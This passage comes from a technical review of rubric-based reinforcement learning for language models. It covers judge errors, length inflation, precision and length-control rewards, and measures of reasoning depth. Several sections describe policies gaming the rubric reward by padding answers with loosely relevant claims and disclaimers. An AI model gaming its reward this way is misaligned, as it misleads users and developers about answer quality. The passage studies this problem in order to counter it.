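One mistake in the second group matters especially for depth. In 17% of all cases, the answer made the main claim but lacked the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. A policy rewarded for such answers can learn to state that the first dose of bicarbonate should be small without learning to explain why, even though the rubric has a criterion for the explanation.

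The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the difficulty comes from checking rubrics in general rather than from one model's blind spots. They may be right, but both training judges are OpenAI models, and another OpenAI model described the mistakes.

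### Detecting the turning point without a judge

Running three frontier models over every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to a question. They then compute how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same answers with only the question:

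gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4, so removing the rubric makes each token about two-thirds as likely on average (e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67). The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

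Within each run, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at between 0.91 and 0.97. The two also peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. A developer with a weak judge could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit would be modest, because stopping where the training judge's score peaked lowered the reference score by at most 1.8 percentage points across the three policy sizes.

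The gap measures only how close the policy has come to the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric omits something important. With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science with the reference judges, far more than the weak-judge runs achieved without it at any point. Many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain, so the model could get most of the credit by copying. A model that knows what to include can evidently achieve high coverage without working anything out.

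### Higher coverage, lower overall quality

The strong judge removed most of the false credit, so its medical run shows what happens when the rubric reward is fairly accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model's answers with those of the base model, the original model before this training. The three reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but they preferred the base model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric.

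Judgements made with and without the rubric often conflicted on the same prompt. Leaving out ties, 432 prompts had a majority verdict both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, or 70%, the verdict favoured the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it.

The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The last column shows the change when the two models answered HealthBench questions instead.

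| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete, even according to judges who had no checklist. Every other quality they rated got worse or stayed about the same. All three judges agreed that completeness rose and that correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell.

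The overall rating also fell in the other runs. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points under the weak judge and about 1 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The trained model did best in science with the strong judge, but still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons there.

None of the ratings measures analytical depth. Better explanations of causes would presumably have raised the overall rating somewhat, but the experiment can't separate such a gain from the losses in other qualities. Rubric training made these answers more complete and worse overall, but the experiment doesn't show whether it improved their analysis.

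The instructions to the rubric-free judges also made it harder for long answers to win. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it is stricter on length than many readers are. Hu and colleagues found that people often preferred GPT-4's more detailed answers to its ordinary ones. The judges also rated conciseness separately, so they had to consider it in every comparison.

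### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to the make-up of the rubrics. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each one required. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria carried 8.6%.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met by base model | Met by trained model |
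|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which the policy can add to almost any medical answer regardless of the case. Mentions of a topic came next, then lists. Specific statements, which require the most knowledge, gained least among the criteria about facts, though they carry half the weight. The share of all presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

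The bus question shows why such a rubric favours longer answers. Suppose an answer meets every criterion except the one on emissions, which has a weight of 2 out of 10. If another sentence about buses has a 5% chance of meeting that criterion, it adds 0.01 to the expected reward. It can't lower the reward, because adding text never makes a met presence criterion unmet. Each extra sentence therefore raises the policy's expected reward until the answer meets all the criteria, even if 19 out of 20 such sentences are useless.

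An absence criterion against false claims would cancel the expected gain from the extra sentence if it also had a weight of 2 and the sentence had a 5% chance of containing the answer's first false claim. But the criterion is either met or unmet, so after the first false claim, further ones don't lower the score. Someone also has to think of including the criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is far easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways in which it might mislead or ramble.

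Rubric writers also have a practical reason to avoid penalties. When Li and colleagues added negatively weighted criteria to their medical training, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which was inaccurate on such criteria, and left them out of RubricHub. A positively weighted criterion can still require that something be absent, such as "contains no incorrect statements", but a penalty is the most natural way to write that requirement.

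Gunjal and colleagues found that their pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score, which was 37.2% with or without them. They suggest this is because a model can't easily foresee the mistakes another model will make. The wording may also have contributed, because their instructions required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and many pitfalls therefore describe an omission. An answer avoids such a pitfall by including the missing content, so the pitfall has the same effect as a criterion that rewards the presence of that content.

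Both studies judged the effect of penalties by HealthBench score, in which presence criteria carry 76% of the weight and absence criteria 22%. A penalty that improved answers by making them shorter and more accurate might therefore lower the score or leave it unchanged.

### Longer answers with more claims

In medicine, training with the strong judge increased the average answer from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or 2.8 times its original length, compared with 4.1 times with the weak judge. In science, answers grew to 1.6 times their original length with the strong judge and 2.4 times with the weak one. Answers grew more with the weaker, more lenient judge in both fields, which makes sense if it credits loosely related text that a stricter judge would reject.

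Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training to see what the growth was associated with. Comparing different prompts would mislead, because hard questions produce both low coverage and many errors. Within a prompt, the share of presence criteria met correlated with length (0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20). For absence criteria, the correlations with length and the number of claims were about zero.

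The correlation between presence criteria and the error rate, the share of claims that were false, was also about zero (−0.008). The rubric-free judges' scale is based on the number of errors, with one or two minor ones earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 30 has three, so the longer answer scores two points lower even though its claims are just as reliable. The drop of 0.85 in factual correctness may therefore reflect more claims rather than less reliable ones, though a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

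Shan and Shao retell these findings as a case study in which the policy exploits presence criteria by writing longer answers full of claims. The original experiment supports this explanation less firmly than they suggest. Presence criteria, length and false claims rose together, but Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established a cause. They did not train a second model on rubrics with more absence criteria to see whether the answers stayed shorter. The judge's errors may also have contributed, since even the strong judge gave credit that all three reference judges rejected.

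*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for controlled experiments in which researchers give the judge a known bias and observe how the policy learns to exploit it. The paper lists verbosity, flattery and self-praise among the faults that rubric training can produce. An equivalent experiment on the rubric would change the mix of presence and absence criteria and keep everything else fixed.

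Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per configuration, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for chance differences between runs. The policies are small, older models, and they tested larger ones only with the weak judge in medicine. A more capable policy might add better content.

The reference judges are also models and may share errors with the training judges. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a narrower task, in which a program can determine the true reward. It describes a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on rewards from deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every output. With one lenient checker, the model had a lower true reward in every replication than a model trained on the exact reward, and the difference was significant in most replications. Training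 on a lenient judge can evidently do harm, but because this task had exact answers, the result is only weak evidence about rubrics that leave out part of what makes an answer good.

### HealthBench against the rubric-free judges

The same strong-judge run in medicine raised the model's HealthBench score by almost half, from 0.214 to 0.316, but the rubric-free judges rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower overall than the base model's. In the weak-judge run, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, which Mahmoud and colleagues take as confirmation that the policy had become worse. By that reasoning, the strong-judge policy became much better, which the rubric-free ratings do not support.

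HealthBench also scores answers with a rubric, so its score rises mainly with completeness. In this experiment, the gain is strong evidence that the answers became more complete, because physicians wrote the criteria, the policy had not trained on them, and a model from outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The same improvement appeared in the rubric-free judges' assessments. The gain is weak evidence that the answers were better overall, because HealthBench hardly measures how much harder it is for a reader to find one urgent instruction in a text 1.7 times as long. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues and Li and colleagues report have the same limitation.

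The rubric-free result is a less certain measure of how much training harmed the answers than the 78.4% figure suggests. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the result was much closer: the rubric-free judges favoured the base model on 407 of 718 prompts and the trained model on 311, again excluding ties. The judges disliked the trained model's answers more where the answers had grown more, which is consistent with the added length causing the harm.

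None of the three studies that used HealthBench asked physicians or patients to choose between answers from before and after training. Goel and colleagues asked experts to compare research plans, and the experts preferred the trained model's. This training differed from Mahmoud and colleagues' in several ways that could explain the better result. The policy was larger, the judge had to look for flaws in each part of the plan, and training stopped before the two judges' scores diverged. Most importantly, the policy was limited to 750 words, so it had to drop something whenever it added something.

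## Rewards that stop paying for length

A fixed word limit, like the 750 words that Goel and colleagues allowed for research plans, works when all the questions need answers of about the same length, but training prompts usually vary much more. The bus question deserves several hundred words, while a question about the normal dose of a painkiller may need only two sentences. Several groups have therefore changed the reward so that extra text stops raising it at a different point for each question. Some penalize superfluous sentences, some keep changing the rubric, and some give shorter answers a bonus.

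### Precision as part of the reward

FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues propose, combines coverage with precision. To calculate precision, a judge identifies the sentences that helped to meet each criterion the answer meets, and those sentences share one credit equally. If B spends four sentences on lifetime cost, each gets 0.25. With a fifth, each would get only 0.2. A sentence that helps to meet several criteria gets the sum of its shares.

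The judge then reads the whole answer and sets a threshold for it. Sentences whose credit reaches the threshold count as needed, unless they repeat an earlier one. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct, and a sentence with several claims fails if any of them is wrong.

The reward is the F-score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage ÷ (β² × precision + coverage)

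With β = 1 the two count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. At β = 1, A scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.75 and B scores 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.44, so A now ranks above B despite its lower coverage. The 12-sentence version of B, which has the same coverage as the full 40 sentences, scores 0.89.

An ordinary average would be easier to exploit than the F-score. A single correct sentence on lifetime cost has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.3. Its average is 0.65, not far below A's 0.75, but its F-score is only 0.46. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model on the ordinary average, high precision made up for omissions, so coverage reached only 26.2%, compared with 32.5% under the F-score.

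Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on RubricHub's medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training, measured coverage and precision. It also compared each trained model's answers with the base model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
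| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, with heavier absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Coverage, with criteria added during training (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Judge's preference over the base model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

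The paper doesn't name the unit of length, but it is almost certainly characters, because training used a limit of 2,000 tokens. In English, 9,195 characters are roughly 2,000 tokens, so many answers from the model trained on coverage probably reached the limit. One answer, to a user who asks whether allergies cause coughing, ends with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, then starts again under a new heading. This happens several times before the text breaks off in the middle of a sentence about a decongestant.

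The paper's abstract compares FORK's 68.0% win rate with OnlineRubrics' 10.6%, but the contrast with ordinary coverage training, at 3.1%, is even larger. The abstract also describes the coverage of the two as similar, which is generous for the model with the 68.0% win rate, because its coverage gain was about a quarter smaller than ordinary training's. A second model, trained with β = 1.25, matched ordinary training's coverage of 35.8% with answers less than half as long. On ResearchQA, ordinary training raised coverage from 48.3% to 64.4%, while FORK raised it to 58.9%, a gain about a third smaller.

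Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the extra length to rubrics made up mostly of presence criteria. If they are right, stronger absence criteria should shorten the answers. In one of two relevant runs in the table, Ryu and colleagues added two absence criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. In the other, they had a model raise the weights of the absence criteria already in the rubric. Answers stayed almost as long in both runs. This doesn't refute the explanation, since two new criteria count for little among about 30. But once a single sentence has broken such a criterion, it also stops deterring padding, whereas under FORK every superfluous sentence lowers precision.

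GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Compared with the base model, FORK raised completeness from 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06, left correctness and relevance about the same, and lowered conciseness from 5.58 to 4.49. The model trained on coverage scored only 5.34 for completeness, although it met more of the rubric's criteria than the FORK model and wrote 2.6 times as much. The judge evidently rates answers as less complete when their content is hard to find.

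### How much the judge's instructions matter

The win rates in the table depend on the judge's instructions, which Ryu and colleagues took from Mahmoud and colleagues. These instructions heavily penalize long answers that contain errors. With a different set of instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and that of a FORK variant whose answers averaged 6,748 characters rose from 20.7% to 88.6%.

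Ryu and colleagues did not repeat the test for the models trained on coverage, reasoning that their win rates were already very poor. But the variant's win rate had been poor too, so a model at 3.1% might also have improved enormously, as might the trained model in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. The result that held under both sets of instructions was that FORK's answers beat the base model's, on the medical test questions and on HealthBench. No people compared the answers.

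Training directly on a judge's preference gave nearly the same win rate as FORK. The judge weighed coverage, correctness and necessity, then chose between the policy's answer and the base model's. FORK's main advantage in this experiment was five more points of coverage.

### What precision does to analysis

FORK counts a sentence as needed only if it helps to meet a criterion, so a good point that the rubric's writer didn't foresee lowers an answer's precision and its reward. Ordinary coverage ignores such points. If A added a correct sentence on fire safety in the depot, which no criterion mentions, its coverage would stay at 0.7, but its precision would fall to 8/11 and its reward from 0.75 to 0.71.

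Explanations may also score worse because sentences that make the same point split the credit for it. A could need four sentences to argue that electric buses pay for themselves only above a certain mileage, and each would earn 0.25 of the credit for lifetime cost. B gives a figure from a brochure in one sentence, which earns the full credit. If the judge set the threshold at 0.3, A's whole argument would count as superfluous. The judge is supposed to choose a low threshold for questions that call for lists or steps, but the instructions don't cover arguments.

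Ryu and colleagues tested the method by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those it had marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. The sentences deleted up to that point were therefore unnecessary for meeting the rubric, but the test can't show whether they explained anything.

One of their examples does suggest that precision can remove bad analysis. The problem is to find the work a force does on a particle moving once around a circle. Both trained models calculate the right answer, 2π. The FORK model stops there, but the model trained on coverage adds a verification step in which it wrongly treats the force as conservative. That would make the work zero, so the model explains away the contradiction and keeps its original answer.

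### Rewarding accuracy alone

A reward for accuracy alone encourages a policy to write less, because a shorter answer has fewer sentences that could be wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward of 1 if a judge found no unsupported factual sentences in the answer and 0 otherwise. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

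They also trained models on coverage alone, and on a mixture that gave half the weight to full support, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to a judge's preference over the base model's answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Full support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
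| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The fall in coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 overstates the accuracy reward's effect on this model. Both figures are averages over four benchmarks. On one of them, which asks for facts about people from memory, coverage fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, even the one for coverage. On the other three, the accuracy reward lowered average coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43. The evidence from the DeepSeek model is stronger because its coverage fell on all four benchmarks, from an average of 0.364 to around 0.2.

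As in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, support scores under the coverage reward seem to be low because the answers make more claims, rather than because the claims are much less reliable. During training, support for individual claims changed much less than the share of fully supported answers did.

The mixture was the only reward that improved both models on full support, an unfamiliar checklist benchmark and creative writing. With it, an answer with one sentence that fails the check keeps its credit for coverage but loses all its credit for support. That loss is the same however many sentences fail, whereas FORK counts each one.

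### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* keeps coverage as the reward but removes a random selection of criteria at each training step. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If criteria 3 and 4 of the bus rubric drop out, A scores 7/7 and B scores 5/7. If criteria 4 and 5 drop out at the next step, A scores 5/7 and B scores 7/7.

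Over many steps these differences average out. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the scale of an answer's expected advantage. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that a trick for meeting one criterion will then be rewarded unreliably, while an answer that is better in many respects will still do well. They present this as a motivation, not a proven mechanism. The method itself does not penalize surplus text.

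They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the models' answers to questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA. The table shows these scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
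| Medicine | about half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | about half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores with and without dropout are close, so stopping training at the right moment would give a developer most of the benefit of dropout. But finding that moment requires a reference judge such as Claude, which costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

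Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. Its late average was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, against 23.2% without dropout. The published gain of 3 points comes from the first run. The gains in medicine could therefore be noise, though the 7-point gain in science would be harder to explain that way.

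In the science results at step 600, the largest model met 55.9% of the criteria that ask for comparisons when trained with dropout and 41.9% without it. Dropout also raised the share of limitations criteria it met from 52.4% to 64.8%, but the share for examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%. Prolonged training on a fixed rubric therefore seems to damage comparisons and caveats more than examples. By step 600, every answer from the model trained without dropout ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists, which left less room for comparisons. The effect of dropout was less consistent in the smaller 4-billion-parameter model, which gained 6 points on comparisons but lost almost 4 on limitations when 30% of the criteria were dropped.

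A rubric may also repeat the same requirement several times. One medical question in RubricHub asks only for the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Its rubric has 16 criteria. Some require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a list of at least three anatomical factors, and at least two uses each of two synonyms for the condition, while another requires a brief answer. A policy that learns to satisfy the other criteria will write far more than the parent of an injured child wants to read.

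Independent dropout rarely removes a repeated requirement completely. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout keeps or drops them together, which raises the chance to 50%. In the published comparisons, it improved scores late in training by 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout. The largest gain came from one of two pairs of runs in the medical setting, and in the other pair independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

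### Adding criteria during training

A rubric can also gain criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes the method behind the OnlineRubrics row, in which a model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a control policy and turns the differences into new criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using o3-mini and eight comparisons to produce the criteria. Their models did better than models trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall rating. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so the gain does not come from testing the models on criteria generated during their training.

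In Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment, the same method produced the highest coverage of any reward but shortened answers by only 5% compared with ordinary coverage training. Adding criteria can make a rubric describe a good answer more fully and still reward the policy for writing longer answers.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies changing rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web and must support its claims with citations. According to Ryu and colleagues, its rubrics draw on search results and record useful new content and undesirable behaviour in the policy's answers, so nobody has to predict every fault in advance. For example, if the policy starts repeating its sign-off, the model that writes the criteria can add one against repetition, provided it detects the problem.

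Ryu and colleagues tried a related idea inside FORK. At every step, the judge wrote new criteria for the faults in the policy's current answers, and these criteria determined precision. Answers averaged 6,699 characters and won 14.3% of comparisons with the base model. When the judge instead checked whether each sentence was needed and correct, answers averaged 4,312 characters and won 44.0%. The alternative instructions to the judge raised both win rates, but the sentence-checking method still had the higher one. Writing new criteria at every step seems to help less than checking every sentence.

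### How a length bonus can reverse an advantage

Length can be measured without a judge, and the simplest correction adds a bonus to the rewards of shorter answers before GRPO computes the advantages. However, this can change the direction of training. Suppose four answers have rewards between 0.70 and 0.76, and the two shortest get a bonus. Each advantage below is the answer's reward minus the group's mean.

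| Answer | Quality reward | Advantage | Length bonus | Reward with bonus | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.74 | +0.01 | 0 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.76 | +0.03 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |

Training now reinforces only the worst answer. It suppresses answer 3, which received neither a bonus nor a penalty, because the bonuses raised the group's mean by 0.03 and answer 3 had been only 0.01 above the previous mean.

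Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often such reversals happen under an existing method, GR³. That method comes from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) and multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

adjusted reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

The adjustment multiplies the reward, so an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. If A and B form a group and α is 0.3, A's coverage of 0.7 with 10 sentences becomes about 0.63, and B's coverage of 0.8 with 40 sentences becomes about 0.54. A scores higher, as it does with FORK. But B would have received the same reduction even if all 40 of its sentences had been needed and correct.

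Weng and colleagues applied the formula to stored groups of answers. When the rewards were fine-grained scores, it reversed the sign of the advantage for 11.7% of answers on average, and for 18.6% when the scores came from a judge with a rubric. When they reduced the same scores to two values, good or bad, it reversed the sign for 0.3% on average. Answers to open questions often score within a few hundredths of each other, so a small adjustment can move a score across the mean. Right-or-wrong rewards, as in mathematics, leave a much wider gap between scores.

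The reversals account for part of the quality lost to length control. With GR³, Qwen3-4B kept 75.5% of the average gain from training without length control. When Weng and colleagues set the reversed advantages to zero during training, the model kept 86.8%, with answers of about the same length.

### Length as a secondary preference

Weng and colleagues propose an alternative called quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS). It computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. All other advantages stay the same, so no advantage can change sign.

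In the example, only answers 3 and 4 are eligible. If they have 300 and 500 words, their average is 400 and answer 3 is 25% shorter. The full bonus requires an answer to be 50% shorter, so it gets half. The size of the full bonus depends on how far quality separates the answers:

full bonus = spread × [0.3 + 0.3 × (1 − gap ÷ spread)]

The gap is the difference between the best and worst favoured answers, 0.02. The spread is the best reward in the group minus the 25th percentile, 0.76 − 0.715 = 0.045. The full bonus is then 0.021. Adding half of it raises answer 3's advantage from 0.01 to about 0.02, still below answer 4's 0.03. Answers 1 and 2 get no bonus for being short. If answers 3 and 4 had been equally good, the gap would have been zero and the bonus larger.

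Adjusting the bonus to the group matters, as does preventing advantages from changing sign. A constant bonus also prevents sign changes, but the model trained with it kept only 82.0% of the quality gain. QGLAS kept 102.0%, so it scored slightly higher than training without length control.

Weng and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the other two consist of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks. The reward came from a reward model. The token counts include the reasoning trace.

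| Training of Qwen3-4B | Instructions | Difficult requests | Creative writing | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 4,207 |
| With GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| With GRLC | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 29.1 | 2,877 |
| With QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 2,845 |

GRLC, which NVIDIA developed for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, adjusts the reward separately for short reasoning traces and short answers. It gives a further bonus to the shortest trace and the shortest answer in a group if their quality is high enough relative to the rest of the group. At nearly equal lengths, QGLAS scored higher than both other methods in each of three training runs, by 2 to 4 points on average. On a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, it kept 98.4% of the gain from training on quality alone while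 using 32% fewer tokens.

Stronger compression did reduce quality. When Weng and colleagues doubled the bonus, Qwen3-4B used 46% fewer tokens than without length control, and its average score fell to 29.0. A length bonus also doesn't distinguish useful words from unnecessary ones. If the reward model gives two answers the same score because it gives no credit for a good explanation in one of them, QGLAS will favour the answer without it.

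### Gains without much extra length

Training on quality alone raised Qwen3-4B's average from 20.5 to 32.0, while its output grew by only 11%. QGLAS produced a slightly higher average still, with 25% fewer tokens than the base model. These results suggest that reward training doesn't improve scores only by making models write more, since the gain remained when the output became shorter.

However, total token count is a poor guide to answer length, because a model that cuts 500 tokens from its trace and adds 500 to its answer has the same total. The published figures do not separate trace tokens from answer tokens, so the judge of the open-ended tasks may still have seen longer answers from the trained model. This may also explain part of the contrast with Ryu and colleagues' experiment, in which coverage training made answers almost four times as long. Their policy was an older model without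 a separate reasoning trace.

About nine-tenths of the average gain comes from creative writing. Instruction-following scores fell, and the drop was much larger on GLM-4.7-Flash, from 53.0 to 40.1. Nearly all of the drop had already happened without length control, so length control wasn't the main cause. Training with the reward model may have produced a style that GPT-4.1, which judged the open-ended tasks, also rated highly. A policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may exploit some other preference of the reward model, such as one for a confident tone, and QGLAS would not prevent that.

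The experiment with a rubric is better evidence of real improvement. When Weng and colleagues replaced the reward model with a judge that used rubrics, Qwen3-4B improved on all three benchmarks, including IFBench, where its score rose from 29.2 to 33.1. With QGLAS it reached 33.4, and its average output across the benchmarks fell to 2,960 tokens. IFBench checks whether a model followed verifiable instructions, so extra text is unlikely to raise the score. The gain is small, though, and following an instruction exactly requires much less analysis than advising a city on its buses.

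## Measuring reasoning effort apart from token count

A reasoning trace, like an answer, can be long without containing much analysis. Most of a reasoning model's output is in the trace. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of costs across several benchmarks, found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on.

Researchers usually measure reasoning effort by counting reasoning tokens. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examination questions, defends this practice by noting that each token takes one pass through the model and that providers report the count even when they hide the trace. Models divide text into tokens differently, but their counts for identical text differed by less than 9%, while the lengths of their outputs differed about fivefold. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) also uses token counts but calls them a coarse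 proxy.

Token count is a coarse measure of reasoning effort because ten repetitions of one check count the same as ten new steps. A judge could rate the reasoning trace for depth, as it rates an answer, but the trace may not show how the model really reached its conclusion. Some newer measures are therefore based on the computation behind each token, or on how removing part of the trace affects the answer.

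### When a prediction settles

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure reasoning effort by the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in the model's later layers, which they call the deep-thinking ratio. A language model normally converts only its last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. They apply the same step to the output of every earlier layer, which gives a provisional prediction at each. For some tokens the provisional prediction is close to the final one after a few layers, and for others it keeps changing until near the last layer.

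To compare a layer's prediction with the final one, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(average of the two predictions) − ½ H(final prediction) − ½ H(layer's prediction)

H is entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the model's layers.

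Suppose a model with eight layers is working on the bus question and writes that the break-even mileage "is about 62" thousand kilometres a year. Since 0.85 × 8 = 6.8, which rounds up to 7, only layers 7 and 8 count as late. The divergences, invented for this example, are:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | layer 2 |
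| about | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | layer 5 |
| 62 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | layer 7 |

One token in three settles late, so the ratio is 1/3. The pattern resembles a real example in the paper, where words such as "and" and "is" settled early and the results of calculations settled late.

The definition is looser than the name suggests. If the final layer is certain of a token, an earlier layer reaches the threshold by giving that token a probability of only about 30%. Only the first crossing counts, so if the divergence for "62" had dipped to 0.4 at layer 3, then risen to 0.9 and stayed there until layer 6, the token would count as settled at layer 3 and the ratio would be 0, even though the model had revised its prediction more often.

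### How well the ratio tracks accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested four open models, two of them at three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of eight settings. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, and each model answered every question 25 times. Across the 32 combinations of setting and benchmark, the average correlation between accuracy and token count was −0.59, while the average correlation between accuracy and the deep-thinking ratio was 0.69.

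These figures make both relationships look stronger than they are for individual answers. The researchers sorted the answers into five bins by each measure, then correlated the measure with the bins' average accuracy. If five evenly spaced bins had accuracies of 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, the correlation across bins would be 1, but the correlation between an answer's bin and whether it was right would be only about 0.06.

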